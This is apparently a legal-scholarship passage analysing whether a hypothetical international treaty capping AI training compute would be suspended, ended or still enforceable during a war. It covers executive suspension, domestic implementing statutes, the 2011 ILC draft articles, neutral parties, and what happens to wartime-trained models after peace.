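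With this clause, the court would not have to infer intention or weigh the cap against military need. Even Sutherland accepted that war does not suspend provisions about what states must do in wartime. The developer's defence would fail, and evidence that A's army wanted the model could affect only the developer's sentence. The company that had surrendered its chips might still own them but would have to leave them in the monitored facility, because Article V requires large clusters to be kept there. The data-centre operator could turn away the inspector from B but would have to admit the one from C.

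A clause that allowed suspension might borrow from the naval treaties:

> If a Party is at war and considers that the war materially affects its national defence, it may suspend Article IV for the period of hostilities by notifying all other Parties. The suspension begins on notification and covers only training runs that the Party's government has authorised in writing. When hostilities end, Article IV binds the Party again, and the Party shall transfer every model trained under the suspension to the custody of the technical body.

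The developer would still lose, because only the government can suspend the cap and the developer never asked it for permission. If A had notified the other parties and authorised the run beforehand, the developer would have a complete defence, provided the implementing statute follows the treaty. Under a clause as broad as the one from 1936, A could have suspended every obligation on the first day of the war, as Britain did, and the developer could then have trained the model without asking anyone.

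The last sentence of the clause deals with a problem that the naval powers could leave to a postwar conference. Other governments could count an oversized battleship and argue about what to do with it, but someone can copy a model before the war ends. Custody would not cover copies that the developer had already published, so a careful government would make secrecy a condition of its authorisation.

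The suspending clause could also have an effect its drafters did not want. Because it mentions only Article IV, a court would probably infer that the other articles continue during a war, including the duty to admit inspectors. The operator who turned away the inspector from B would have a weaker case than under a treaty with no war clause. Negotiators who wanted to suspend the cap would need to deal with inspection in the same clause.

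Even with the preserving clause, A's government might announce that it was suspending the limits, as Ukraine's did with the mine treaty. The developer would then rely on its government's announcement, the prosecutors would rely on the treaty, and the judge would have to decide which to follow.

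## When courts would follow the government instead of deciding

If A's government announced that it was suspending the AI treaty, a judge in A would probably accept the suspension, regardless of the treaty's wording or the military evidence. Cardozo meant his test for times when the executive and the legislature had left their wishes unclear, and once they have acted, a court has much less to infer. But suspending the treaty would not necessarily clear the developer, because the charge rests on a statute. If A had U.S. law, its courts could resolve the whole prosecution without applying Cardozo's test.

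### Alvina Wagner's will

On 23 December 1941, twelve days after the United States declared war on Germany, Alvina Wagner of California made a will leaving everything she owned to four relatives in Germany. She died the following year. Six relatives in California claimed the estate, arguing that state law let foreigners abroad inherit only if their own country gave Americans the same right. In 1943 the Alien Property Custodian, the federal official who took over enemy property, claimed whatever the Germans had inherited and sued the Californians for it.

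The government wanted the treaty with the enemy to be in force, because the custodian could take nothing from the Germans unless they had inherited something. The 1923 treaty gave German heirs three years to sell inherited American land and withdraw the proceeds. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Clark v. Allen* (1947), Justice William O. Douglas began from the premise that war "does not necessarily suspend or abrogate treaty provisions". But he wrote that a provision might be incompatible with a state of war, as in *Karnuth*, or might conflict with a national policy that the president or Congress had adopted. He approved Cardozo's approach and looked for such a policy in the Trading with the Enemy Act and the orders presidents had issued under it.

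Those rules kept Germans out of the country, banned commercial dealings with them and stopped anyone from sending money abroad for their use. Douglas assumed that the rules ended the heirs' right to sell the land and withdraw the proceeds, but he found no policy against their owning the land. The custodian could represent enemy heirs in inheritance cases, which implied that they could inherit. The custodian did not have to take their property, and any property he took could still go towards paying their American creditors. His power also covered the property of friendly foreigners, so if that power cancelled the German treaty, it would also have cancelled similar promises to Britain and Norway. The president had express authority to stop foreigners from acquiring property but had not used it against inheritance.

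The Germans' right to inherit the land had therefore survived, and the government could take the land from them. Because the government wanted this result, the case is weak evidence that a court would keep a treaty in force against the government's wishes. Douglas also refused to decide whether a defeated and occupied Germany could still perform its obligations. He called that "essentially a political question" and noted that the political departments had not treated Germany's collapse as ending the treaty.

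### What wartime orders would show about AI

If a judge read A's wartime AI orders as Douglas read the Trading with the Enemy Act, different orders would affect different parts of the treaty. A ban on sending technical data to B would resemble the ban on sending money to Germany, and it would conflict with the duty to share inspection results but not with the training cap. A power to requisition chip clusters would resemble the custodian's power to take property. It would not by itself show that A had abandoned the cap, because the army could use the chips to run existing models. But if A's legislature funded a military training run of 10^27 FLOP, it would be very hard to argue that national policy still applied the cap to the army.

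An unused government power could help the prosecution. Suppose A's legislature let the president exempt companies from the cap during the war, and the president exempted two laboratories but not the developer. Douglas treated the unused power to block inheritances as a sign that inheritance could continue. By the same reasoning, the two exemptions would suggest that the cap still applied to everyone else.

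The prosecution would also be evidence that the executive considered the cap in force, because federal prosecutors are part of the executive and would hardly bring the case if the president had declared the cap suspended. The developer's lawyers would look for signs that another part of the government disagreed, such as a general's testimony that A could not win without larger models. A court would probably give more weight to formal orders than to such testimony. Douglas got little help from the State Department, which had said in 1918 that such treaty provisions were not in force during the war and apparently thought the opposite by 1945.

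### Overloaded ships

The United States has suspended a treaty limit somewhat like a training cap. The International Load Lines Convention of 1930 restricted how heavily owners could load ships on international voyages. Roosevelt (1941) proclaimed an unlimited national emergency on 27 May, and on 9 August he suspended the convention for as long as the emergency lasted. The United States did not enter the war until four months later.

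Roosevelt acted on the advice of Francis Biddle, the Acting Attorney General, who could not have relied on the rules about treaties between enemies. *The Attorney General Invokes Rebus Sic Stantibus* (Briggs, 1942) quotes Biddle's argument that a treaty stops binding a state when the basic conditions behind it have essentially changed. *Rebus sic stantibus*, roughly "while things stand thus", is the traditional name for this doctrine. Biddle thought the conditions the convention assumed were "in almost complete abeyance", according to *Authority of the President to Suspend Certain Provisions of the ABM Treaty* (Yoo and Delahunty, 2001). He also advised that the president needed no approval from the Senate or Congress as long as he was only suspending the convention, not ending it.

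Briggs was scathing about Biddle's authorities. Biddle had quoted the British lawyer Sir John Fischer Williams but left out his conclusion that a state can be released from a treaty in this way only if every interested party agrees or a tribunal decides it. Biddle also cited an edition of a leading textbook that had not yet come out. Briggs was unsure that the suspension was necessary. Washington had moved tankers to carry oil up the Atlantic coast for reshipment to Britain, but the convention did not cover ships sailing between American ports.

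These objections did not stop the suspension, which lasted more than four years. In December 1945, Truman (1945) proclaimed that the suspension was "no longer necessary or desirable" and ended it from 1 January 1946, and the convention applied again without a new treaty.

Load lines are a fairly close match for a training cap. Both are numerical safety limits that mostly restrict private businesses and hold back capacity a government may badly want in an emergency. But an overloaded ship mainly endangers its own crew and cargo, and its owner can load it properly for the next voyage, whereas the effects of suspending a training cap can outlast the suspension and reach neutral states.

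Biddle's reasoning also applies less well to an AI treaty. He thought the convention depended on peacetime conditions, which is hard to argue about a treaty written for rivals who distrust each other. A president's lawyers would do better to rely on the loss of verification, if A really could no longer monitor B.

### The president's power to suspend

Biddle's opinion was advice to a president. American lawyers have disagreed since the 1790s about whether a president alone can suspend a treaty. Yoo and Delahunty quote Alexander Hamilton's view that he could. James Madison replied that a president had no more right to suspend a treaty in force as law than to suspend any other law. President Washington did not suspend the French treaties that had prompted the argument, and Congress abrogated them in 1798.

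Later presidents were less cautious. In 1876 Ulysses Grant suspended only the extradition clause of an 1842 treaty with Britain, because Britain had released two fugitives the United States wanted. He told Congress he would not hand over fugitives to Britain unless Congress signalled that he should. The clause took effect again when Britain resumed complying with it. A president could cite this example to suspend the training cap and leave the rest of an AI treaty in force.

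As lawyers in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, Yoo and Delahunty advised that a president could suspend a treaty whenever he thought it served the national interest, even if doing so broke international law. The office disowned that claim in *Status of Certain Opinions Issued in the Aftermath of the Terrorist Attacks* (2009). It found that presidents had traditionally suspended treaties when Congress, the treaty itself or a recognised rule of international law allowed it. Another party's material breach or a fundamental change of circumstances could justify a suspension. The office did not decide whether a president had any wider power.

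President George W. Bush never tested the broader claim, because four weeks after the memo he used the missile treaty's withdrawal clause instead, as the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* records.

Under the 2009 approach, A's president would have a strong case for suspending the cap if B had secretly broken it. If the war were the only reason, the president's lawyers would have to show that international law lets war suspend a treaty of this kind. The judges in *Karnuth* and *Techt* faced much the same question, but the lawyers would be answering it for a client who wanted a particular result.

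### Who could challenge a suspension

Few people could sue the president for suspending a treaty. In 1978 President Carter gave notice that he was ending the defence treaty with Taiwan, and Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without hearing argument. Justice William Rehnquist and three colleagues considered the dispute a political question, which the Constitution leaves to the president and Congress to settle. Justice Lewis Powell disagreed, but thought the suit premature because Congress as a whole had not challenged Carter.

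Rehnquist's opinion in *Goldwater* had only four votes, so the case does not establish that courts can never review the end of a treaty. Carter had also used a termination clause, while a president who suspended the MIRI draft would have no such clause to rely on, so judges might have more reason to question the suspension. During a war, though, they would probably be even less willing to order a president to honour an arms limit, and they could cite Rehnquist's opinion as a credible legal reason to refuse.

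A challenger would also need standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. A scientist who feared that larger models would escape human control would probably fail this test, because everyone in the country shares that risk. A laboratory that had obeyed the cap and lost contracts to a rival that ignored it would have a better claim. Neutral C would normally have to complain through diplomacy. Yoo and Delahunty cite an 1884 decision in which the Supreme Court said that enforcement of treaties depends on "the interest and honor of the governments" that made them.

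The developer would have standing, because a defendant who faces prison has an obvious injury. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Bond v. United States* (2011) that a defendant may challenge the statute behind the charge. Prosecutors had charged Carol Anne Bond under the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention after she spread toxic chemicals where her husband's lover would touch them. The Court let her argue that Congress had intruded on the states' powers. The success of the developer's defence would still depend on whether the treaty has any bearing on the crime.

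### Whether the treaty is law in court

A treaty can bind the United States internationally without giving American judges a rule to apply. A treaty is self-executing if courts can enforce it without further legislation. The treaties in *Techt* and *Clark* were self-executing, since each gave individual heirs a right that overrode state law.

*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) shows what happens when a treaty obligation is not self-executing. The police had never told José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican citizen on death row in Texas, that he could contact his consulate. The International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review his conviction and those of other Mexicans in the same position. The US Supreme Court accepted that the ruling bound the United States internationally, but held that it was not law that American courts could enforce. The Court read the US commitment in the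 UN Charter to comply with such rulings as a promise of future action by the political branches. President Bush had ordered state courts to obey the ruling, but the Court held that he could not turn the obligation into domestic law by himself.

An American court would probably put the MIRI draft in the same category. Its training cap is a promise by governments, and Article IX requires them to pass national laws, which they would hardly need if the treaty itself bound companies. Another reason is that federal courts have refused since 1812 to punish conduct that no statute makes a crime. If A had never passed an implementing statute, the court would acquit the developer without considering the war.

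### The crime in the implementing statute

A has passed a statute, though, and suspending the treaty does not repeal that statute. The president makes treaties with the Senate's consent and may be able to suspend them alone, but both houses of Congress must agree to repeal a federal statute. Suspension would remove A's obligation to punish large training runs, at least towards B, but A's own law would still forbid them.

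How much the suspension helps the developer depends on the statute's wording. If Congress made it a crime to use more than 10^24 FLOP in a training run without a licence, and did not mention the treaty, the judge could convict without deciding whether war had affected the treaty. The developer's lawyer could argue that Congress only meant to keep a promise to other countries and that the promise had lapsed. But Congress might have had its own reasons for the limit, such as preventing accidents at home, and judges rarely treat a law as expired because one of its purposes no longer applies.

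Congress might instead have tied the offence to the treaty. The War Crimes Act partly does this. Its definition of a war crime incorporates certain treaties, including the Geneva Conventions, according to a U.S. Department of Justice memo on Taliban detainees. If A's statute incorporated the treaty limit, a valid suspension would probably leave nothing to punish. The court would need to consider compatibility and intention only if the president had not already suspended the limit.

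A third kind of statute would let the president suspend the offence by proclamation. The court would then have to check that the president had followed the procedure and that the proclamation covered the developer's training run. A general announcement that the treaty was "no longer operative" might not be enough if Congress required a written exemption for each company.

American practice offers some support for treating the treaty and the statute separately. The federal crime of torture is based on obligations under the Convention Against Torture. In 2002 the Office of Legal Counsel claimed that Congress could not regulate the interrogation of enemy fighters at all, but it rejected that position in a 2009 opinion. That opinion quoted the office's head, Steven Bradbury, who had told the Senate that the crime generally applied to interrogations under the president's wartime authority. This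 shows that a treaty-based crime can still apply during a war, but the parallel is imperfect because the president had not suspended the torture treaty, so the United States was still bound by it.

The load lines of 1941 are a closer example in one respect. Roosevelt's proclamation covered international voyages under the convention, but a 1935 statute governed load lines in the coastal trade. Briggs cites a bill to amend that statute, which passed in June 1941. So the United States was changing its domestic limits through legislation the same summer Roosevelt suspended the international ones by himself.

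Counsel could also challenge Congress's power to create the crime. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), a case about a treaty with Britain to protect migratory birds, the Supreme Court held that Congress could pass a law to carry out a treaty even if it might otherwise have lacked the power to do so. If A's statute depended entirely on the AI treaty for its constitutional basis, counsel could argue that suspending the treaty had removed that basis. The argument would probably fail because Congress can regulate interstate commerce, and companies buy chips and electricity for large training runs to sell the resulting models nationwide. A careful Congress would state in the statute that it was relying on both its commerce power and its power to carry out treaties.

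### What the government could and could not waive

The executive could still protect the developer without changing the law. Prosecutors could decline to bring charges or drop them, and the president could pardon the developer for a training run it had already completed. But a president cannot pardon future crimes, so the pardon would not authorise a second one.

A promise not to prosecute would be less secure, because federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges and a new president might take a different view of the war or the model. A developer that trained its model because officials assured it the cap no longer applied would have a respectable defence, since American courts have sometimes refused to convict people who reasonably relied on official advice about the law. This developer could not use it, because it trained its model before anyone in A's government had mentioned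 the cap.

The president could not cancel the crime for everyone. The Constitution requires presidents to take care that the laws are faithfully executed, and the Office of Legal Counsel criticised the 2001 memo partly for giving too little attention to that duty. The Office also recognised that a valid law may raise serious constitutional problems if it stops a president from carrying out essential responsibilities in a particular case. An army training a model to defend A's power grid could make that argument, and perhaps so could a company working under an army contract, but it would not help a developer that had acted on its own.

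The executive has more freedom over inspections. If the statute leaves the schedule of visits to the regulator, the regulator could postpone every visit by B's inspectors without asking Congress. But if the statute gives inspectors a right of entry, the data-centre operator would be safer relying on an amendment than on an official's assurance. The government could also release the company's surrendered chips from monitoring if the statute allowed it. It would normally have to pay to requisition them permanently, because the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use.

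None of these waivers would affect A's promises to C, so a president could pardon the developer and still leave A in breach of the treaty.

### Britain and China

A British judge would be even less likely to consider the older tests in a criminal case. British ministers can make and end treaties, but a treaty does not change domestic law unless Parliament legislates. In the *Miller* case (2017), the UK Supreme Court held that ministers needed an Act of Parliament before giving notice to leave the European Union, because leaving would change domestic law and remove rights people held under it. The Bill of Rights of 1689 declares it illegal for the Crown to suspend laws without Parliament's consent. If Parliament had made oversized training runs a crime, a minister's announcement that the AI treaty was suspended would not change the offence unless the Act provided for that.

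Parliament could quickly give ministers the power to lift a cap on AI training. Days before Britain entered the Second World War, it passed the Emergency Powers (Defence) Act 1939, which allowed the government to make regulations that amended or suspended other Acts. If a similar law were in force, a British court would ask whether a regulation had lifted the cap and whether ministers had stayed within their powers. It would have little reason to ask whether the cap was compatible with war.

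Chinese courts would probably leave the question to the political authorities. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, decides whether to ratify or abrogate important treaties, and it can issue binding interpretations of statutes. China's constitution has no general rule that treaties override domestic law. Under the Criminal Law, a court can convict only if a law expressly makes the conduct a crime, so a prosecution over a training run would need a domestic offence, as it would in Britain or the United States. The Administrative Litigation Law keeps acts of state in defence and foreign affairs out of the courts, which would hinder a company that sued to challenge a suspension. A Chinese judge faced with an unclear statute would be much more likely to seek guidance from higher authorities than to develop a rule like Cardozo's.

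## Whether the limits would be suspended or ended, and for which states

If a judge in State A found, or A's government announced, that the training cap did not operate during the war with B, someone would eventually have to decide whether the cap had ended or was only suspended. The answer would matter most after the war, because a terminated treaty could be hard to replace. Under American law, a new treaty would need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. A would also need to know which states the cap no longer protected, since C had stayed neutral.

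### Two fugitives from Italy

In *Karnuth*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the War of 1812 permanently ended the treaty right to cross at Niagara. After the Second World War, American courts reached a different result about extradition treaties, which also impose continuing obligations on states.

In 1931 an Italian court convicted Tommaso Argento in his absence of a 1922 murder and sentenced him to life imprisonment. By the time Italy requested his extradition under an 1868 treaty, he had lived in the United States for decades. Argento argued that the treaty had ended when the two countries went to war in December 1941. The 1947 peace treaty gave each Allied country six months to tell Italy which of its prewar bilateral treaties with Italy it wanted to "keep in force or revive", and treated the rest as abrogated. The State Department listed the extradition treaty in its notice to Italy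 in February 1948 but never submitted the notice to the Senate. The officials holding Argento conceded that a treaty "once dead" would need the Senate's consent again, so he would go free if the war had ended it.

In *Argento v. Horn* (1957), Judge Potter Stewart held for a federal appeals court that the war had "merely suspended" the extradition treaty. He found no earlier decision about extradition, and he thought that extradition treaties fitted neither of Justice Sutherland's two groups, treaties that survive war and treaties that war annuls. He therefore relied on the two governments' conduct, including their treating extradition as available for nine years. Stewart admitted "a certain circuity of reasoning" in deciding that the governments had not needed a new treaty because they had not made one.

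Vincenzo Gallina also argued that the extradition treaty could not cover the armed robberies he committed in Sicily in October 1945 and March 1946, because it was suspended at the time. In *Gallina v. Fraser*, Judge J. Joseph Smith (1959) rejected this argument. Extradition treaties normally cover crimes committed before the treaty existed, so he saw no reason to exclude crimes committed while a treaty was only suspended. He held that the treaty needed to be operating only when Italy made its demand. Judge Waterman (1960), in *Gallina v. Fraser*, affirmed the decision on appeal and adopted Smith's opinion.

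Smith thought extradition between enemies was "obviously out of the question" during a war, yet he described the treaty as "merely inoperative during war, not null and void". On that reasoning, a duty that can't be performed between enemies can still resume with peace, so even A's duty to admit B's inspectors might only be suspended. But Smith distinguished *Karnuth* partly because he saw no possibilities for mischief in an extradition treaty between countries with an ocean between them. A judge might well see such possibilities in a treaty between neighbours that limits military technology.

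These cases are hard to use during a war mainly because both judges had hindsight. Stewart could look at a peace treaty, a diplomatic notice and nine years of practice. A judge trying the developer while A and B were still fighting would have no such evidence, and would do better to decide only whether the cap applied on the day of the training run.

The extradition cases also show what could happen to a statute tied to a treaty. American extradition law applies only while a treaty with the other country exists. Once the Italian treaty resumed, officials could use the statute for Italian requests again without Congress re-enacting it. Similarly, if A's implementing statute punished runs above the treaty limit "in force", it could apply again once that limit resumed.

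Prosecutors could not rely on *Gallina* to charge the developer after the war for a run that was lawful at the time. Robbery had been a crime in Italy throughout, and the revived treaty only allowed Gallina's extradition. If A's statute had no limit to enforce when the developer trained its model, the run was not a crime, and the US Constitution forbids making it one retroactively.

### How much training fits into a suspension

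A training cap can lose much of its value in a month of suspension, whereas an extradition treaty loses little while suspended because the fugitive may still be there to extradite when it resumes.

Suppose the developer has 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each rated at 989 trillion operations a second. A large training run might use 40% of that capacity, or about 4 × 10^19 operations a second across the cluster. At that rate, it would pass the cap of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours and reach 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. Scher and colleagues' figure of under three hours for 10^24 FLOP assumes the chips work at full speed. A cluster of newer chips would be faster.

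The state of war between the United States and Italy lasted from December 1941 to September 1947, which would have been long enough for about seventy consecutive runs of 10^26 FLOP. For much of this time there was no fighting. Smith wrote that the war had "a merely technical existence" when Gallina committed his first robberies, but Smith still treated the extradition treaty as suspended. If A's courts also tied suspension to a formal state of war, a ceasefire without a peace treaty could leave the cap suspended for years. After the Korean War armistice in 1953, decades passed without a peace treaty.

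### The 2011 articles

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties, with commentaries* (2011) start from the rule that armed conflict does not by itself end or suspend a treaty, either between states that are fighting each other or between one of them and a state at peace. The Commission did not adopt a presumption that treaties continue, because it doubted that existing law supported one.

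A court following the articles would first apply any clause in the treaty about war. If there was none, it would interpret the treaty in the ordinary way. The Commission left the parties' intention out of this step because drafters rarely reveal their intentions about war, although it accepted that interpretation involves intention anyway. If the answer was still unclear, the court would consider the treaty's subject matter, purpose, content and number of parties, along with the conflict's territorial extent, scale, intensity and duration.

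These factors would make the cap hard to suspend in a small border war. A's army could hardly claim to need a larger model for a few weeks of skirmishing, and the International Law Commission wanted to limit a war's effects on treaties when many of the parties are not fighting. If B's forces were advancing on A's capital, the same factors would favour suspension much more strongly.

The final annex of treaties likely to continue during a war has no entry for arms control, and neither did the 2008 draft. Prosecutors who wanted to rely on the annex would have to fit the AI treaty under another heading, though the omission does not mean that war suspends arms limits.

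The best argument that the limits survive war might be that the treaty belongs with those that establish international organisations, since the MIRI draft creates an Executive Council and a technical body. The International Law Commission says that war generally leaves such treaties unaffected, but that sometimes only particular provisions are implied to continue. The Council could continue to exist, and even meet, while the cap was suspended.

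Another heading is "multilateral law-making treaties", a term the Commission itself calls "somewhat problematic". The Commission quotes McNair's definition, which covers treaties that make rules for the parties' future conduct without creating an international regime or system. The cap is a rule of that kind, but the inspectors and approvals make the treaty as a whole look very much like a regime. Prosecutors could then try the heading for permanent regimes. But the usual examples of those are boundaries and neutralised territory, and a halt that the parties mean to lift once superintelligence is safe is not obviously permanent.

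The articles would help prosecutors more on procedure. A state that wants to suspend a treaty because of a war has to notify the other parties or the treaty's depositary, the official who keeps its records. If it doesn't, the treaty continues to apply, according to the United Nations note on the articles. When the developer began training in the original case, A's government had told nobody that it was suspending the cap, so under the articles A was still bound by it.

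Notification takes effect when the other parties receive it, but they can object within a reasonable time. If they do, the question stays open until the states settle it peacefully. The International Law Commission set no deadline for objections because it thought one would be unrealistic during a conflict. At the speeds above, a developer could pass the cap on the day the notice arrived and finish a run of 10^26 FLOP before C objected.

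Under Article 12, a state can also lose its right to suspend a treaty if, knowing the facts, it agrees that the treaty continues or behaves as though it has accepted this. Prosecuting the developer might therefore weaken A's own claim to suspend. If prosecutors told the court for months that the war had not affected the cap, B and C could use those statements against A when its army later wanted an exemption. The Commission softens the rule by recognising that a state may not be able to judge the war's effect on a treaty at the outset.

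Suspending the treaty would not remove obligations that A also has under general international law. This is an important safeguard for some treaties, because much of their content would bind states even without the treaty. But no general rule of international law limits the size of a training run, so nothing would replace the cap if it were suspended.

### How much authority the articles have

No state has to follow these articles. The UN General Assembly took note of them in 2011 and postponed deciding their form, first to 2014 and then to 2017. Zrilič (2022), in *Armed Conflicts and the Law of Treaties*, reports that governments agreed in 2017 not to turn them into a convention yet, and that there was little political will to do so. He thinks parts of the articles may reflect customary law, which binds states without a treaty, but that many provisions remain ambiguous and contested. An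 international tribunal first applied them only in 2020, in an investment dispute over the war in Syria, and Zrilič thinks it misunderstood the subject.

A judge in A could still use the articles as a careful summary of state practice and earlier cases. The International Law Commission was wary of the cases, calling national judgments a "problematical source" because courts may follow their governments or rely on policy that has little to do with international law. Its own survey supports this caution, since France's highest court held in 1943 that war had not suspended the lease provisions of a 1930 treaty with Italy, but in 1948 that the same treaty had lapsed as far as leases were concerned.

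A principle from one of the Dutch cases in the survey would suit the AI limits. A man who wanted to marry objected to producing a certificate required by a 1905 convention, arguing that the war had ended the convention. The Dutch Court of Cassation replied in 1948 that the convention's provisions could be suspended only "in so far and for so long as" they had become untenable. A court that applied this principle to the cap would ask whether A's defence had really become impossible under it, and would ask again as the war changed.

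The Institute of International Law's *The Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties* (1985) is shorter and equally non-binding. The Institute is the same association that adopted the Christiania rules of 1912, but its 1985 resolution no longer lists political treaties among those that war terminates. A developer who relied on that part of the 1912 rules would therefore be citing a position the Institute has since abandoned. The resolution also states, without the International Law Commission's qualifications about particular provisions, that armed conflict between members does not affect a treaty establishing an international organisation.

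The Institute of International Law's 1985 resolution, however, does not require notice or provide a way to object. If a court followed only that resolution, A's failure to notify anyone would matter less. Under both the resolution and the Commission's text, war does not automatically suspend treaties, and the Commission borrowed from the Institute on self-defence and aggression.

### Which state attacked

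Under both texts, a state acting in lawful self-defence may suspend a treaty to the extent that the treaty is incompatible with its defence. An aggressor may not end or suspend a treaty because of the war if doing so would benefit it. If B attacked A, A might therefore be allowed to train a model above the cap to protect its networks, while B would still be bound by the cap.

The right of self-defence lets a state suspend treaty obligations, but not end them, and only as far as its defence requires. It does not override treaty provisions designed to apply in armed conflict, such as those of the Geneva Conventions. Prosecutors could repeat their argument from the preamble here, but it would be weaker because the drafts do not mention war.

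The developer's lawyers could cite the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which the International Law Commission quotes when discussing environmental treaties. The Court asked whether such treaties were meant to impose "obligations of total restraint during military conflict". It did not think the treaties could have been intended to deprive a state of the right to defend itself, although states had to consider the environment when deciding what was necessary and proportionate. By the same reasoning, a judge might refuse to read the cap as a total prohibition during an invasion, but still require A's army to consider the danger to everyone else before exceeding it.

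The rule against aggressors would be very hard to apply in time. Each side would probably claim to be defending itself, and the articles leave the UN Security Council mainly responsible for deciding which was the aggressor. The International Law Commission says the question remains "in limbo" until the Council decides. In a war between the United States and China, either country could veto the decision.

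A's own judges would be even less likely to settle the question. To hold the developer to the cap on this ground, a judge would have to find, during the war, that A had started it illegally. The courts that avoided deciding whether a president could end a defence treaty would be unlikely to make that finding.

### What A still owes to C

Britain and the United States considered the position of neutral parties like C after the Second World War, in letters of January 1948 that the International Law Commission reproduces. The State Department's legal adviser said that war had ended or suspended non-political multilateral treaties only between opposing belligerents, and that these treaties had generally remained in force between belligerents and neutrals. The Foreign Office took much the same view, and gave postal and air-navigation conventions as examples.

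An arms limit is not plainly "non-political", so the letters do not settle whether A remains bound to C. The Institute of International Law does not distinguish between political and non-political treaties on this point. It says that war between some parties to a multilateral treaty does not automatically end or suspend the treaty between them and the remaining parties.

A can easily suspend a postal treaty for an enemy, B, and keep it in force for a neutral, C, by carrying only C's mail. It can do the same with inspections by admitting C's inspector and refusing B's. But it cannot suspend the cap on training for B alone, because a run of 10^26 FLOP would exceed the cap and break A's promise to C as completely as its promise to B.

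If A and B were at war and C were neutral, A could still owe the cap to C but not to B, so C, but not B, could complain if A breached it. B would likewise be bound to C but not to A. Neither enemy could therefore lawfully train a model above the cap as long as it still owed it to one neutral state, although C might have little power in practice to make them comply.

This could decide the developer's case without a ruling on whether the cap still applies between A and B. If the statute punishes runs above the limit "in force", prosecutors could argue that the limit remained in force between A and C. The developer's lawyers would reply that A accepted the cap only because B did. That may be why A agreed, but A made the promise to all the parties, and C gave up the right to train large models in return. The prosecution has the better argument unless A has also suspended the cap towards C.

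The Vienna Convention's peacetime rules support the same conclusion. Article 58 lets some of the parties agree to suspend a treaty among themselves only if the suspension does not affect the other parties' rights or performance and does not conflict with the treaty's purpose. If A and B released each other from the cap, they would plainly affect C, which would face the risk of a model escaping from either of them. A judge could find the rule persuasive even though it does not govern how war affects treaties.

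A could seek a release from C in several ways, most simply by asking for one. C might agree to a few training runs by A's army if C could monitor them or take custody of the finished models. The International Law Commission accepts that states can amend treaties during a war and that enemies can make agreements with each other, through a neutral state if necessary. C could therefore also carry an offer from A to B to keep the cap or to raise it by the same amount for both.

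If C refused, A could rely on self-defence. The Commission thought cases involving treaties with third states were less likely to arise but did not exclude them. A would have to show that it could not defend itself adequately without a larger model, and that burden would be heavier against C because C has done nothing to A.

A third possibility is that B broke the cap first. The articles preserve the ordinary rules on breach, and Article 60 of the Vienna Convention lets an innocent party suspend a treaty if another party's breach "radically changes the position of every party". Arms limits are an obvious example. If A could prove that B had trained a forbidden model, A could suspend the cap towards C as well, without relying on the war. But proof would be hard to obtain after the inspectors had left.

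A small neutral state with no data centres arguably should not be able to restrict A while A is fighting for its existence, and in that extreme case the rule on self-defence probably gives A what it needs. In a less desperate war, C's objection deserves considerable weight, because C has no say in how carefully A or B would run a larger model and could suffer if either lost control of it.

The result would be quite different if the United States and China were the only parties, because there would be no third party like C to hold either of them to the cap. The Foreign Office thought that non-political treaties whose only parties were enemies would probably be suspended and revive automatically, but said the case had not yet arisen. Governments that want a cap to survive a war would therefore have reason to include states likely to stay neutral.

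### A wartime model after peace

Under the 2011 articles, states can agree to revive a treaty after a war, even if the war ended it. The International Law Commission's example is the Italian peace treaty provision that the State Department used for extradition. If a state suspended a treaty because of the war but did not end it, the treaty can resume at the request of one or more parties, without a new agreement. Whether it resumes depends on the factors that justified the suspension. The Institute of International Law says suspended treaties should resume "as soon as possible" unless the states agree otherwise.

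Resumption would stop A from starting another run above the cap, but it would not remove a model that A had already trained. If A had validly suspended the cap towards every party, that model would be lawful, and the MIRI draft has no clear rule for it. The draft's exemption for models that existed before the agreement would not apply, but its training cap concerns carrying out a run, which A would already have finished. On the most natural reading of the draft, the developer could keep using the model unless it was superintelligent. Further training would be harder to justify because it would add to a run that had already passed 10^24 FLOP.

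Miotti's text is much clearer because it also forbids possession and use. The developer would break the revived treaty by keeping the model, even though training it had been lawful. A's government might then have to order the developer to delete it. The developer could claim a vested property right in the model and ask for compensation, but ownership does not normally include a right to keep something after a legislature has banned it.

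If A had remained bound to C, the run would have been a breach from the beginning, and C would have a stronger claim. A state that breaks an obligation has to restore the earlier situation as far as it can, unless the burden would be out of all proportion to the benefit. C could ask A to delete the model and withdraw anything derived from it, but A's engineers would still know what they had learned from training it.

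B might object to resumption for a different reason. If A trained a model during the suspension and B did not, restoring the cap would preserve A's lead, since B could no longer catch up lawfully. B could claim a fundamental change of circumstances, one of the other grounds that the 2011 articles leave open. Zrilič explains that the parties must not have foreseen the change, and that it must affect an essential basis of their consent and radically transform the obligations they still have to perform.

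Courts have seldom accepted such claims. Zrilič describes one exception, when the European Court of Justice upheld the suspension of a cooperation agreement with Yugoslavia after war broke out there in 1991, but he suspects that the country's break-up mattered more than the war. B would have particular trouble meeting the last condition, because its duty to stay below 10^24 FLOP would not have changed. B would be complaining that A had gained an advantage, and might refuse to return to the cap until A gave it up.

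A peace treaty could deal with the problem directly. The Italian treaty gave the Allies six months to name the treaties they wanted to keep, and negotiators could set a similar deadline for models. Each side would declare every model it had trained during the war, hand over those above the cap to the technical body, and delete any remaining copies of them. Inspectors could check whether a large cluster of chips was back under monitoring, but a hidden copy of a model would be much harder to find because it can fit on a few storage drives.
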